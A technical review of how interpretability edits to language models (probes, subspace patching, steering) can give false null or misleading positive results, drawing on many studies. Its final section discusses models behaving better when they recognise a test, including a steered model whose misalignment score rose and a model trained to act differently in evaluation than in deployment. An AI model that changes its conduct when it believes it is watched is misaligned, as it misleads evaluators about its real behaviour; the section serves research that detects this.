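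Their probes predicted a sentence's parse tree, which records which words depend on which. A depth probe predicts how far each word is from the top of the tree, and a distance probe predicts how many steps separate two words. They also trained distance probes with two and three layers, which can detect non-linear encodings. To edit a representation, they repeated the step

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\nabla_h L\big(p(h),\, s'\big),$$

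where $p$ is the probe, $s'$ the desired parse, $L$ the probe's error and $\eta$ the step size. They stopped when the error no longer fell. With a non-linear probe, the direction of each step depends on the current $h$, so this edit is not confined to a fixed concept subspace.

The method worked on a BERT model trained to fill in masked words. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the missing word can be "was" if the woman saw only the boy, or "were" if she saw that both were falling. Editing towards the plural reading with the three-layer distance probe raised the probability of plural verbs at several layers, including 6 to 14. The depth probe had no consistent effect, which Tucker and colleagues took as a sign that BERT uses a distance-based representation of syntax.

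In a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, none of the probes produced edits with a consistent effect. How likely the model was to start its answer in the first of two noun phrases depended more on which layer was edited than on which reading the edit encoded.

The null result for the question-answering model had more support than most, because parse trees read from the edited representations had the intended structure and the method had worked on the masked-word model. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the question-answering model "simply did not use such structure", but added that the results could not definitely prove this.

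Both checks were weaker than they looked. The edit works by changing a probe's prediction, so reading the tree back from the same probe would succeed by construction. The positive control used a different network, and fine-tuning could have changed which parts of the representation the later layers read.

### A probe that edits the wrong copy

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) write that redundancy could explain the null result. In their example, a representation contains two identical copies of the syntactic information, and the network reads one copy while the probe reads the other.

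For example, let $h = (s, s)$, where $s$ is +1 for one reading and −1 for the other. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate, while the probe has learned $p(h) = h_2$. The probe is perfectly accurate, and its gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the edit turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$. This flips the probe's prediction but doesn't change the network's output.

Tucker and colleagues addressed this with dropout, which sets a different random part of the probe's input to zero for each training batch. A probe that relied only on $h_2$ would fail whenever dropout removed $h_2$, so the probe learns to use both copies. If it learns $p(h) = (h_1 + h_2)/2$, its gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the edit changes both coordinates equally. They turned off dropout when making the edits.

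This false negative can occur with a linear encoding, since each copy is linearly readable. Using a non-linear probe doesn't prevent it, because that probe can also ignore one of the copies. Some of the probes behind the 2021 null result were non-linear.

Linear erasure handles this example better. After iterative nullspace projection removes the second coordinate, the next probe finds the copy in the first. LEACE removes both copies at once, because the class means differ along $(1, 1)$. AlterRep stops after eight directions, so it could leave further copies untouched. None of these methods changes a copy stored at a token that the researcher doesn't edit.

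To measure redundancy in real models, Tucker and colleagues split each token's 768 numbers at layer 4 into two halves. They trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between each half and the word's depth in the parse tree. The results are in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits:

| BERT model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
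| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Natural language inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the halves of the question-answering model's vectors held separate information about depth, the whole vector would hold about 5.5 nats. It holds 2.8, so the second half adds only about 0.1 nats to the first. This is within the margin of error, as the standard deviations were up to 0.2.

The figures are good evidence that both halves contain much the same information. They don't show that the later layers use both halves, or that the halves encode the information in the same form, because mutual information measures information in any form.

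### How much the dropout probes changed

Dropout probes had much larger effects than ordinary probes on the question-answering model. The difference was clearest in sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" When Tucker and colleagues edited layer 2 with an ordinary distance probe, the answer probabilities shifted by at most 2% between the two readings. With a dropout rate of 0.5, they shifted by roughly 20%. Dropout also increased the effects on sentences with relative clauses or a telescope, though those effects were smaller.

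Depth probes trained with dropout also had clear effects in the masked-word model. The 2021 null result for depth probes was therefore a false negative, and it had created the apparent preference for distance over depth.

Redundancy may not fully explain the null result in question answering. The 2022 experiments used BERT-base instead of the larger models from 2021, and the sentences with the biggest effect were of a type that the earlier study had not tried in question answering. Tucker and colleagues also trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data, compared with 30 before, and the ordinary distance probe had an even smaller effect with only 30 passes. But the increase from 2% to 20% came from the same model and the same sentences, so these differences cannot explain it.

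The dropout probes parsed less accurately than the ordinary ones, so better parsing can't explain their larger effects. A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it will edit a network. The size of the edits is a more serious concern. Tucker and colleagues compared probes at the same probe error, and a probe that spreads its edit over many coordinates may have to move the representation further to reach that error.

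Editing layer 4 to insert the correct parse also improved the question-answering model's performance on 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Here, the singular "was" identifies the cabinet as the answer. Dropout usually increased the gain. General damage to the representation would be unlikely to improve performance.

Tucker and colleagues tested two BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference, one of which was also trained on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. Both models answered "entailment" to every ambiguous test item, and no edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1%, with or without dropout.

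They also inserted correct parses into items such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced", where the first sentence does not entail the second. The ordinary model still answered "entailment" every time and stayed at 50% accuracy, which is consistent with it ignoring sentence structure. The HANS-trained model stayed at 99%, but this result is largely uninformative because the model had almost no room to improve. Inserting incorrect parses would have been a better test for that model.

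### When removing one copy is not enough

In the two-copy example, the network reads one copy and the probe edits the other. A harder case is overdetermination, the two-rocks problem that Mueller describes. Here the network reads both copies and either is enough to produce the output, so there is no single correct copy to find.

The opposite edit can reveal these copies. Suppose that the output is 1 when the network detects the concept and 0 otherwise. A removal starts with both copies present, and an insertion starts with both absent. The table shows whether each edit changes the output:

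| How the network reads the copies | Remove copy 1 | Remove copy 2 | Remove both | Insert copy 1 | Insert copy 2 | Insert both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only copy 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either copy is enough | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs both copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Mueller recommends both switching off active components and activating inactive ones, because either kind of edit alone can miss a cause. For example, if the network needs two components to be active together, activating one while both are inactive has no effect, but switching one off while both are active does.

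Testing several components together would find more redundant causes, but there are too many combinations to try them all. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, which form a manageable 10,296 pairs but about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time. Backup components are easier to find, because a researcher can switch off the primary component and then look for components that start to affect the output.

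More varied test data can also help. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third that uses both to predict country names. In a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may always be active together and so look redundant. Questions that activate only one detector would distinguish them.

Mueller objects to accepting some missed causes to keep the search manageable, because networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others. If so, the missed causes would not be a random sample, and null results taken together could give a distorted picture of what networks use.

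### A positive result through an inactive pathway

Counterfactual edits can also produce misleading positive results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that an edit can change the output as if it had changed a concept, while acting through a pathway that is normally inactive. The edit they study is subspace activation patching, a swap along chosen directions. For one direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the representation of input B with

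$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

For the patch to have an effect, $h_A$ and $h_B$ must differ along $v$, and later layers must respond to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues point out that $v$ can meet these two conditions by combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one. $h_A$ and $h_B$ differ along the disconnected direction, but no later layer responds to it. The dormant direction could affect the output, but $h_A$ and $h_B$ have the same value along it.

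For example, let one component of a network produce $h = (c, d)$, where the concept $c$ is +1 for input A and −1 for input B, and $d$ is 0 for both. Later layers ignore $c$ in this component but would respond to $d$. The network gets the concept from another component, which contributes $u = c$, and its output is $o = u + 2d$. We now patch from A into B along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

| Edit to input B | $h$ | $u$ | Output |
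|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Replace all of $h$ | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Patch only along $v$ | (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

The patch gives exactly the output for input A, although this component contributes nothing to the output in the unedited network. Replacing all of $h$ has no effect. A subspace patch that works better than replacing the entire component is therefore a warning sign.

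Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should be common in a transformer's MLP layers, which expand each token's vector, apply a non-linearity and then project the result back down. The expanded vector is typically four times as long as the output, so the projection discards at least three quarters of its directions. This leaves many disconnected directions that a patch could use.

Distributed alignment search finds a subspace by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. In a task where a language model has to work out which of two people receives something, this method found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The same phenomenon was found in the recall of facts.

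Their results don't show that every subspace patch is misleading. In the same name task, they found another direction that did encode the names' positions, and confirmed its role with further tests of the mechanism. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP layer.

The same algebra can also be described as a cancellation. In the example, let $p = (c + d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (c - d)/\sqrt{2}$. Both carry the concept, and $d = (p - q)/\sqrt{2}$, so the next layer can be described as subtracting one copy of the concept from another. On this description, $v$ does encode the concept, but the unedited network cancels its effect. Replacing the whole component gives a null result because it changes both copies equally.

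Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they find it implausible that networks maintain such pairs. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature would have to contain one. The patch has the same effect under either description, so their argument is about what networks are likely to learn.

A direction can be valid even if part of it is disconnected. If $d$ were equal to $c$ instead of always being 0, $v$ would have the same disconnected part, but the component would pass the concept on through $d$. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by removing the disconnected part of $v$ and patching again along $(0, 1)$, which changes the output when $d = c$ but has no effect when $d$ is always 0. This test is straightforward inside an MLP layer, where the next step is a known matrix, but much harder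 when many non-linear layers follow.

Methods that choose a direction by its effect on the output are the most prone to this error, but AlterRep chooses directions only by how well they classify words. In the example with $d = 0$, giving $d$ weight would not help a linear probe classify words, and flipping the direction the probe finds would correctly produce a null result. This and the random-subspace control make a dormant pathway an unlikely explanation for the effect at layer 7.

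The dropout results are less secure because gradient descent through a non-linear probe can move a representation in any direction that lowers the probe's error, including directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary. The larger effects show that the question-answering model can respond to a change in syntax, so the 2021 null result was not good evidence that the model ignores syntax. It is still uncertain how much the unedited model relies on syntax. The better answers don't rule out a dormant pathway, because patching through such a pathway also makes the output fit the inserted value.

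### Early layers in in-context learning

Language models can infer a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for the inferred task in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a query. In a corrupted version of the prompt, the examples no longer followed a consistent relation.

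They then copied the last token's residual-stream vector from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect at layers 0 to 14, began to restore accuracy around layers 15 to 20, and restored it strongly after layer 21.

The early null results probably occurred because the information was still at the tokens of the examples and had not yet reached the last token, so later layers read the corrupted examples as usual. A non-linear encoding can't explain these results, because copying the whole vector copies everything it encodes. The results show that the last token's vector did not determine the task in the early layers, but they don't show that the early layers played no part in inferring it.

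Comparing whole-vector edits with subspace edits is more informative. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues tried to switch the model from one relation to another. In the middle layers, replacing the whole vector began to work at earlier layers than replacing only the concept subspace. A researcher who edited only the subspace at those earlier layers would have underestimated what the vector carried. The information missed by the subspace edit could have been encoded non-linearly, or linearly in directions outside the estimated subspace.

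Editing a small subspace at a late layer was enough to restore most of the accuracy. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the two prompts each edit closed. In the translation task, the second prompt had examples in a competing language instead of corrupted examples.

| Part of the vector copied | Llama 3 8B, relations | Qwen2.5-7B, relations | Llama 3 8B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
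| Whole vector | 98.1% | 100.0% | 72.0% |
| Concept subspace | 78.8% | 83.7% | 40.5% |
| Everything else | 0.0% | −46.9% | 1.0% |

The subspaces had 73, 45 and 92 dimensions, out of 4,096 for Llama and 3,584 for Qwen. Tang and colleagues successfully switched relations 58.8% of the time using Llama's subspace, compared with 2.3% using a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% using one fitted to unrelated relations.

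The translation results suggest that the rest of the vector matters, although the last row looks like strong evidence that everything outside the subspace is irrelevant. Copying the rest of the vector alone closed only 1.0% of the gap, but copying it together with the concept subspace closed 72.0%, compared with 40.5% for the subspace alone. Later layers may depend on both parts together, as in the last row of the two-copy table. Alternatively, the effects may add up, but the rest of the vector alone may be too weak to change the model's top answer.

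An appendix gives a more direct reason to doubt the zero result. Tang and colleagues measured how the examples changed the vector, then added parts of that change to a run without examples. Adding the part outside the concept subspace gave 39% accuracy when the change came from one example and 58% when it came from twelve. They conclude that the concept subspace carries most, but not all, of the recoverable information about the task.

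It is also unclear whether the subspace carries the task or only the answer. Tang and colleagues fitted it by finding directions that vary with the output vectors of the correct answers, and they edited layer 30 of 32. The clean and corrupted prompts in each pair had the same query and so the same correct answer, which means that copying the subspace could have transferred the answer instead of the task. A stronger test would take the subspace component from a clean prompt with a different query about the same relation. If the model then answered the corrupted prompt's query correctly, the component would have transferred the task and not just the answer.

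## Steering and perturbation experiments: how later layers respond to an edit

An edit can change a representation along exactly the direction a network uses for a concept and still leave the output unchanged, because later layers can dampen the change or compensate for it. Researchers have measured how often this happens by making edits larger until the output changes, and by removing single components and observing how the rest of the network responds. Both kinds of experiment give reasons to distrust a null result from one edit at one size.

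### A threshold in the next layer

Let $s$ be the component of a representation along the correct concept direction, with $s = 0$ when the concept is absent and $s = 5$ when it is present. The next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 3)$ and passes the result to the output.

| Concept in the input | Edit | $s$ after the edit | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Add 2 | 2 | 0 → 0 |
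| Absent | Add 4 | 4 | 0 → 1 |
| Absent | Subtract 4 | −4 | 0 → 0 |
| Present | Subtract 1 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Present | Subtract 5 | 0 | 2 → 0 |

Adding 2 has no effect, even though the network uses the concept and the researcher has found the right direction. As with AlterRep's smallest edits, a manipulation check may not reveal the problem, because adding 2.8 moves $s$ past a linear probe's boundary at 2.5 but the ReLU still outputs zero.

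The table also shows that subtraction has no effect at any strength on inputs where the concept is absent, while even a small subtraction has an effect on inputs where it is present. A researcher who tries several strengths in both directions, on both kinds of input, would find the effect easily.

### Saturation and normalisation

A network can also be insensitive at the upper end of a range. Suppose a model chooses between two words and scores the correct one 10 points higher than the other, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.99995. An edit that cuts the lead to 6 points lowers the probability only to 0.9975, although it divides the odds by about 55. A researcher can detect this effect by measuring the difference in scores instead of the probability. This doesn't help when the softmax is inside an attention head, because the later layers receive only the nearly unchanged attention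 weight.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse-autoencoder feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it did. A test that only amplified features would have underestimated how much the model relied on them. Saturation might explain the difference between the two interventions.

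Normalisation weakens an edit more when the original representation is longer. If a steering vector of length 5 is added at right angles to a representation of length 10, and the result is normalised to length 1, the component along the steering vector is $5/\sqrt{125} \approx 0.45$. If the representation has length 100, that component is only about 0.05. The length of a steering vector therefore means little unless it is compared with the length of the representation.

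### Plateaus around real activations

In GPT-2 small, an edit can rotate a representation a long way before the output changes much. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used ten-token texts and rotated the last token's representation at an early layer in random directions, without changing its length. The model's distribution over the next word barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. An added vector at right angles to the representation would have to be 84% as long as the representation to rotate it that far.

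They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the square of a small change and so starts flat in any smooth network. But when they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved one real representation towards another. Let $A$ and $B$ be the vectors of the last token after the first layer for two unrelated prompts. They replaced $A$ with

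$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the representation after the last layer moved. They did this for 1,000 pairs of prompts from English books, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. In trained models, the final representation typically stayed close to the original at first, changed rapidly around the middle, and then stayed close to that of the second prompt. In untrained models with random weights, it moved almost in proportion to $\alpha$. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, which suggests that small edits are more likely to fail in the models that people actually use.

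Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. Two prompts that differ in meaning usually lie in different regions, but the output can change without sharp jumps along the path between two similar prompts. In the smallest Qwen2 model, moving gradually from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" changed the output at a nearly constant rate.

These experiments moved the whole vector, so the edit was certain to reach the second prompt's region at $\alpha = 1$. A linear intervention that swaps only the component in a concept subspace leaves most of the vector unchanged, so the result may still lie in the original region. The flat areas that Gupta and colleagues found around each day of the week show how this can happen with a concept whose encoding is known.

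In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. When they repeated the interpolation with every MLP layer's output held at its average over all the steps, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so the plateaus don't depend on normalisation, although that version was fine-tuned from a model that had it. The evidence comes mostly from example prompts in one model.

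They also found that plateaus become flatter as more layers separate the edit from the measurement. The effect of an edit to an early layer is therefore more likely to disappear, even if later layers don't rebuild the information it removed.

One theory predicts that a plateau should end sooner along a feature's direction than along a mixture of features. According to this theory, a network that packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions must suppress interference between them while still responding to real activations.

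Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B and five other models. To find a direction for a concept such as gender, they averaged the difference between representations of paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then perturbed representations at layer 2 along two concept directions at once and recorded when the change near the end of the network crossed a threshold. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the size of the perturbation needed along each direction alone, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the two components of a mixture that just reaches the threshold. They fitted

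$$\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$, the equation describes an ellipse, and neither direction is special. With a larger $p$, a mixture has to be larger than either pure perturbation, relative to $r_1$ and $r_2$. In Gemma, the average $p$ was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 2.03 to 2.05 for three kinds of control. The strictest control used averages of differences between randomly paired texts, which have the same statistics as concept directions but no shared meaning.

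The result was consistent across models, but the effect was small. When $r_1 = r_2$ and $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture of two concepts needs a perturbation only about 5% larger than a single concept does. Even if the network barely responds to the second direction, a vector halfway between the two needs to be at most 41% longer. So a somewhat inaccurate direction is unlikely to cause a null result by itself, unless the researcher chose a strength just above the threshold.

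Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus may not come from error correction. Plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness that networks learn in training, or a mechanism that returns unusual representations to the region where real ones lie. The existence of plateaus is better established than their cause, and it matters more for interpreting a null result. Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in several other model families but named Gemma as an exception, whereas the later study found plateaus in Gemma using rotations instead of paths between prompts.

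Plateaus make it harder to compare an edit with a random control. If both are too small to leave the plateau, neither changes the output, so the edit gives a null result whether or not the network uses the concept.

The type of random direction used as a control also matters. Heimersheim and Mendel found that directions drawn uniformly at random had much weaker effects than random directions with the covariance of real representations. Uniformly random directions are easier to beat, so using them as the control produces fewer null results but more positive results that are doubtful. Heimersheim later added a note to the report saying he had become less confident in one of its findings, that the model is especially sensitive to directions towards other real representations. Baseline effects found in a follow-up might explain much of the difference.

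### Self-repair after a component is removed

Later layers can respond too little to an edit, as in a plateau, or they can actively offset it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the second case in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they removed one layer's output at a time, replacing it with the same layer's output on other prompts.

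The researchers compared each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score through the residual stream, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the researchers remove the layer's output and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

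Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the removal. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer and now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a weak effect of removal as evidence that a component is unimportant. They had trained the model without dropout, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

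Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and in ordinary text. They tested several Pythia models on a million tokens from the Pile, the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the observed change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

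Many heads in the later layers of different models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model predicted the next word better without the head. An average over many inputs can therefore hide both tokens with complete repair and tokens with none.

**Repair by normalisation.** Some self-repair happens without any later attention head or MLP layer. Let $S$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the representation, and $S'$ its value after the removal. Rushing and Nanda show that, for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers work in parallel, the correct word's score changes by

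$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the representation, removing it shortens the representation, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

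Rushing and Nanda examined one head of Pythia-160M, chosen because it showed this clearly. Among the tokens where the head mattered most, $S$ was larger than $S'$ on 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. They recommend avoiding replacement with zeros, or keeping the normalisation factor at its original value during the edit. Running an experiment with and without the factor held fixed would show whether normalisation caused a null result.

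Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in late MLP layers that partly cancel the output of earlier attention heads. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, and the score falls by only 0.3. This small effect is accurate because the head's net contribution in the unedited network was 0.3.

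If a second head takes over only after the first is removed, however, the first head really was supplying the full amount, and the experiment underestimates its contribution. Both cases count as self-repair by the definition above, so the amount of repair doesn't show how far a null result is wrong. Freezing a fixed set of neurons doesn't solve the problem either. For one head, the neurons that repaired most varied between tokens, and none was in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

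These experiments removed layers and heads, not concept subspaces. McGrath and colleagues list self-repair of features as an open question. A linear intervention on the whole residual stream should make self-repair harder, because it removes everything that earlier components have written to the concept subspace. Later layers would have to recover the concept from other tokens or from a non-linear encoding, as seems to happen with part of speech in BERT.

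Repair was also incomplete on average. If repair is similarly incomplete for concepts and leaves 0.3 points of a 1-point effect, a continuous measure on a large test set should usually detect the remainder.

### Missed effects in gradient-based estimates

Testing every component of a large model separately takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. The method, attribution patching, approximates the effect of replacing an activation $a$ with $a'$ as

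$$(a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a L,$$

where $L$ is the behavioural measure. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component. The formula assumes that $L$ responds linearly to the edit, which is the assumption that thresholds and saturation violate. *AtP* (2024) identifies two kinds of false negative in these estimates.

A gradient estimate of a patch's effect can miss a large change when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, with weight $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ on the first, and $x = 10$. Almost all the attention goes to the first token, and the slope of $\sigma$ is only about 0.000045. If a patch changes $x$ to −10, almost all the attention moves to the second token, and the weight on the first falls by almost 1. The gradient estimate of that change is $-20 \times 0.000045$, or about −0.0009. Recomputing the softmax with the patched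 value and using gradients only for the steps after it fixes this error.

The second kind occurs when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. For example, if a component raises the output by 1 along one path and lowers it by 0.6 along another, its true effect is +0.4. If the gradient overestimates the negative effect as 1, the estimate is 0. *AtP* addresses this with dropout on the backward pass, which randomly removes some of the paths so that the two effects don't cancel every time.

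*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a score that flags unreliable estimates for attention heads, followed by a correction using second derivatives for the flagged heads only. The correction should help when the response is curved near the starting point. It would not help much in the saturation example, where the curvature is also tiny and the corrected estimate would be about −0.01 instead of −1.

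These false negatives are errors in the estimate, and an actual intervention would reveal them. But researchers usually intervene only on the components with the largest estimates, so they may never test the ones the estimate missed. To guard against this, *AtP* sets aside the components with large estimates and patches random subsets of the rest. The results give a statistical bound on the size of any remaining effects, which is more informative than a list of components with estimates near zero.

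### Predicting where steering will fail

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, asked whether a measurement made before the intervention can show which concepts and layers will respond to steering. The main measure uses the logit lens, which treats a representation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, then checks whether the top-scoring word is the correct answer. Call the resulting accuracy at layer $\ell$ $A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$. A second accuracy, $A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell)$, comes from passing the representation through a small trained non-linear network before the same readout. The probe gap is the difference:

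$$\Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell).$$

Billa interprets a large gap as a sign that the layer encodes the answer non-linearly and that steering will therefore probably fail, even though the information is present.

Billa shows that $A_{\text{lin}}$ is a good predictor of steering effects, but does not show this for the gap. For each of 24 two-valued concepts, such as Europe or Asia and metal or wood, Billa added the difference between the two classes' mean representations and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both were close to zero. Among concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B.

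Billa reports no such correlation for the probe gap, but the figures for five broader tasks in Gemma-2-2B allow a rough check:

| Task | Best $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Best $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | Probe gap | Largest rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence | 0.711 | 0.954 | 0.243 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.686 | 0.904 | 0.218 | 0.130 |
| Change a word's form or meaning | 0.512 | 0.647 | 0.135 | 0.244 |
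| Complete an analogy | 0.451 | 0.629 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| Geography | 0.280 | 1.000 | 0.720 | 0.084 |

Geography has the largest gap and the smallest steering effect, as Billa's interpretation predicts. But the sequence task has the second-largest gap and the largest effect. The rank correlation between gap and effect is −0.4, which is weak evidence because there are only five tasks and they also differ in other ways.

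The gap has a more basic problem as a predictor, because it is zero whether both readouts succeed or both fail. At a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer, both accuracies are zero, so the gap is zero even though steering may fail.

A large gap doesn't establish that the encoding is non-linear either. The logit lens tests only one linear map, the one that suits the last layer. If an earlier layer encodes the answer along different directions, an ordinary linear probe could read it perfectly while the logit lens got everything wrong. Billa's non-linear network could learn to map one set of directions to the other, and the gap would then be close to 1 even though the encoding was linear. When Billa trained a linear correction for each layer, answers became readable two to five layers earlier. A gap remained, but Billa had trained the correction on general text and the non-linear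 network on the tasks themselves. The network may also have learned to solve part of a task itself, such as working out which day follows Wednesday.

Billa also reports that logistic-regression probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, although steering at early layers had no effect. This accuracy may be only weak evidence that the concept was linearly readable where steering failed. In the sequence task, the target word was "November", the right answer to only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probes had to tell these prompts from the others, as Billa's description suggests, always guessing "other" would have been 97.7% accurate.

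The clearest false negatives came from steering with the same concept at different layers. Billa built a vector from 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London", then added it to the London prompts. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the middle of the network, the completions were identical to the originals. At layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer also failed in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, but steering at a later layer worked. Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default, and they would have recorded a null result here for a concept that both models use.

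It is not clear why the middle layer failed. Billa attributes such failures to concepts that are present but non-linearly encoded, and writes that $A_{\text{mlp}}$ was above 0.7 for all five tasks at layer 15. The paper's own tables contradict this for the analogy and word-change tasks, where $A_{\text{mlp}}$ first passed 0.5 at layers 20 and 19 respectively. For those tasks, the answer may not have been present yet at layer 15. In other cases, the vector may have been too weak to move the activation off a plateau.

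Directly comparing linear and non-linear steering at these layers would help settle this. Billa proposes amplifying sparse-autoencoder features where ordinary steering fails, but does not test this. Success would be hard to interpret, because amplifying such a feature adds a vector to the representation, which is itself a linear edit. A successful edit could show that the first vector pointed in the wrong direction without showing that the encoding was non-linear.

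### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Researchers also use steering to check safety tests. A language model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Researchers can try to suppress its representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. If nothing changes, they might conclude that the good behaviour doesn't depend on the model recognising the test. If that conclusion is wrong, they would overestimate how well the model behaves in normal use.

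Anthropic used this method on its Claude models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's testing, describes inhibiting vectors related to evaluation awareness and measuring the effect on a range of tests relevant to alignment. The card calls the resulting increases "modest" in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*. Another post, *Balancing rigor and utility*, reports that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

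The result for Sonnet suggests that it originally scored 0% partly because it recognised the test. But a score of 0% can only rise, so general damage from the edit could also have raised it. Researchers could control for this with a random vector of the same length, after checking on unrelated text that it disturbs the model about as much as the edit does.

If the score had stayed at 0%, there would have been several possible explanations besides the reassuring one. The edit might have been too small to leave a plateau, or later layers might have detected the test again from the prompt. Steering could also have introduced a new cue. The post on steering awareness points out that a model may detect the intervention, and that there is no way to know whether this affected the results. If detecting the edit made a model more cautious, that could cancel the effect of suppressing the original representation.

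There is evidence that linear steering can work on a model's awareness of being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness changed how models responded to harmful requests. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, provide something closer to a positive control. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it was being evaluated. After training, it added them more often in evaluations than in deployment, so its behaviour was known to depend on whether it was being evaluated. Steering made the model behave in evaluations as it would in deployment.

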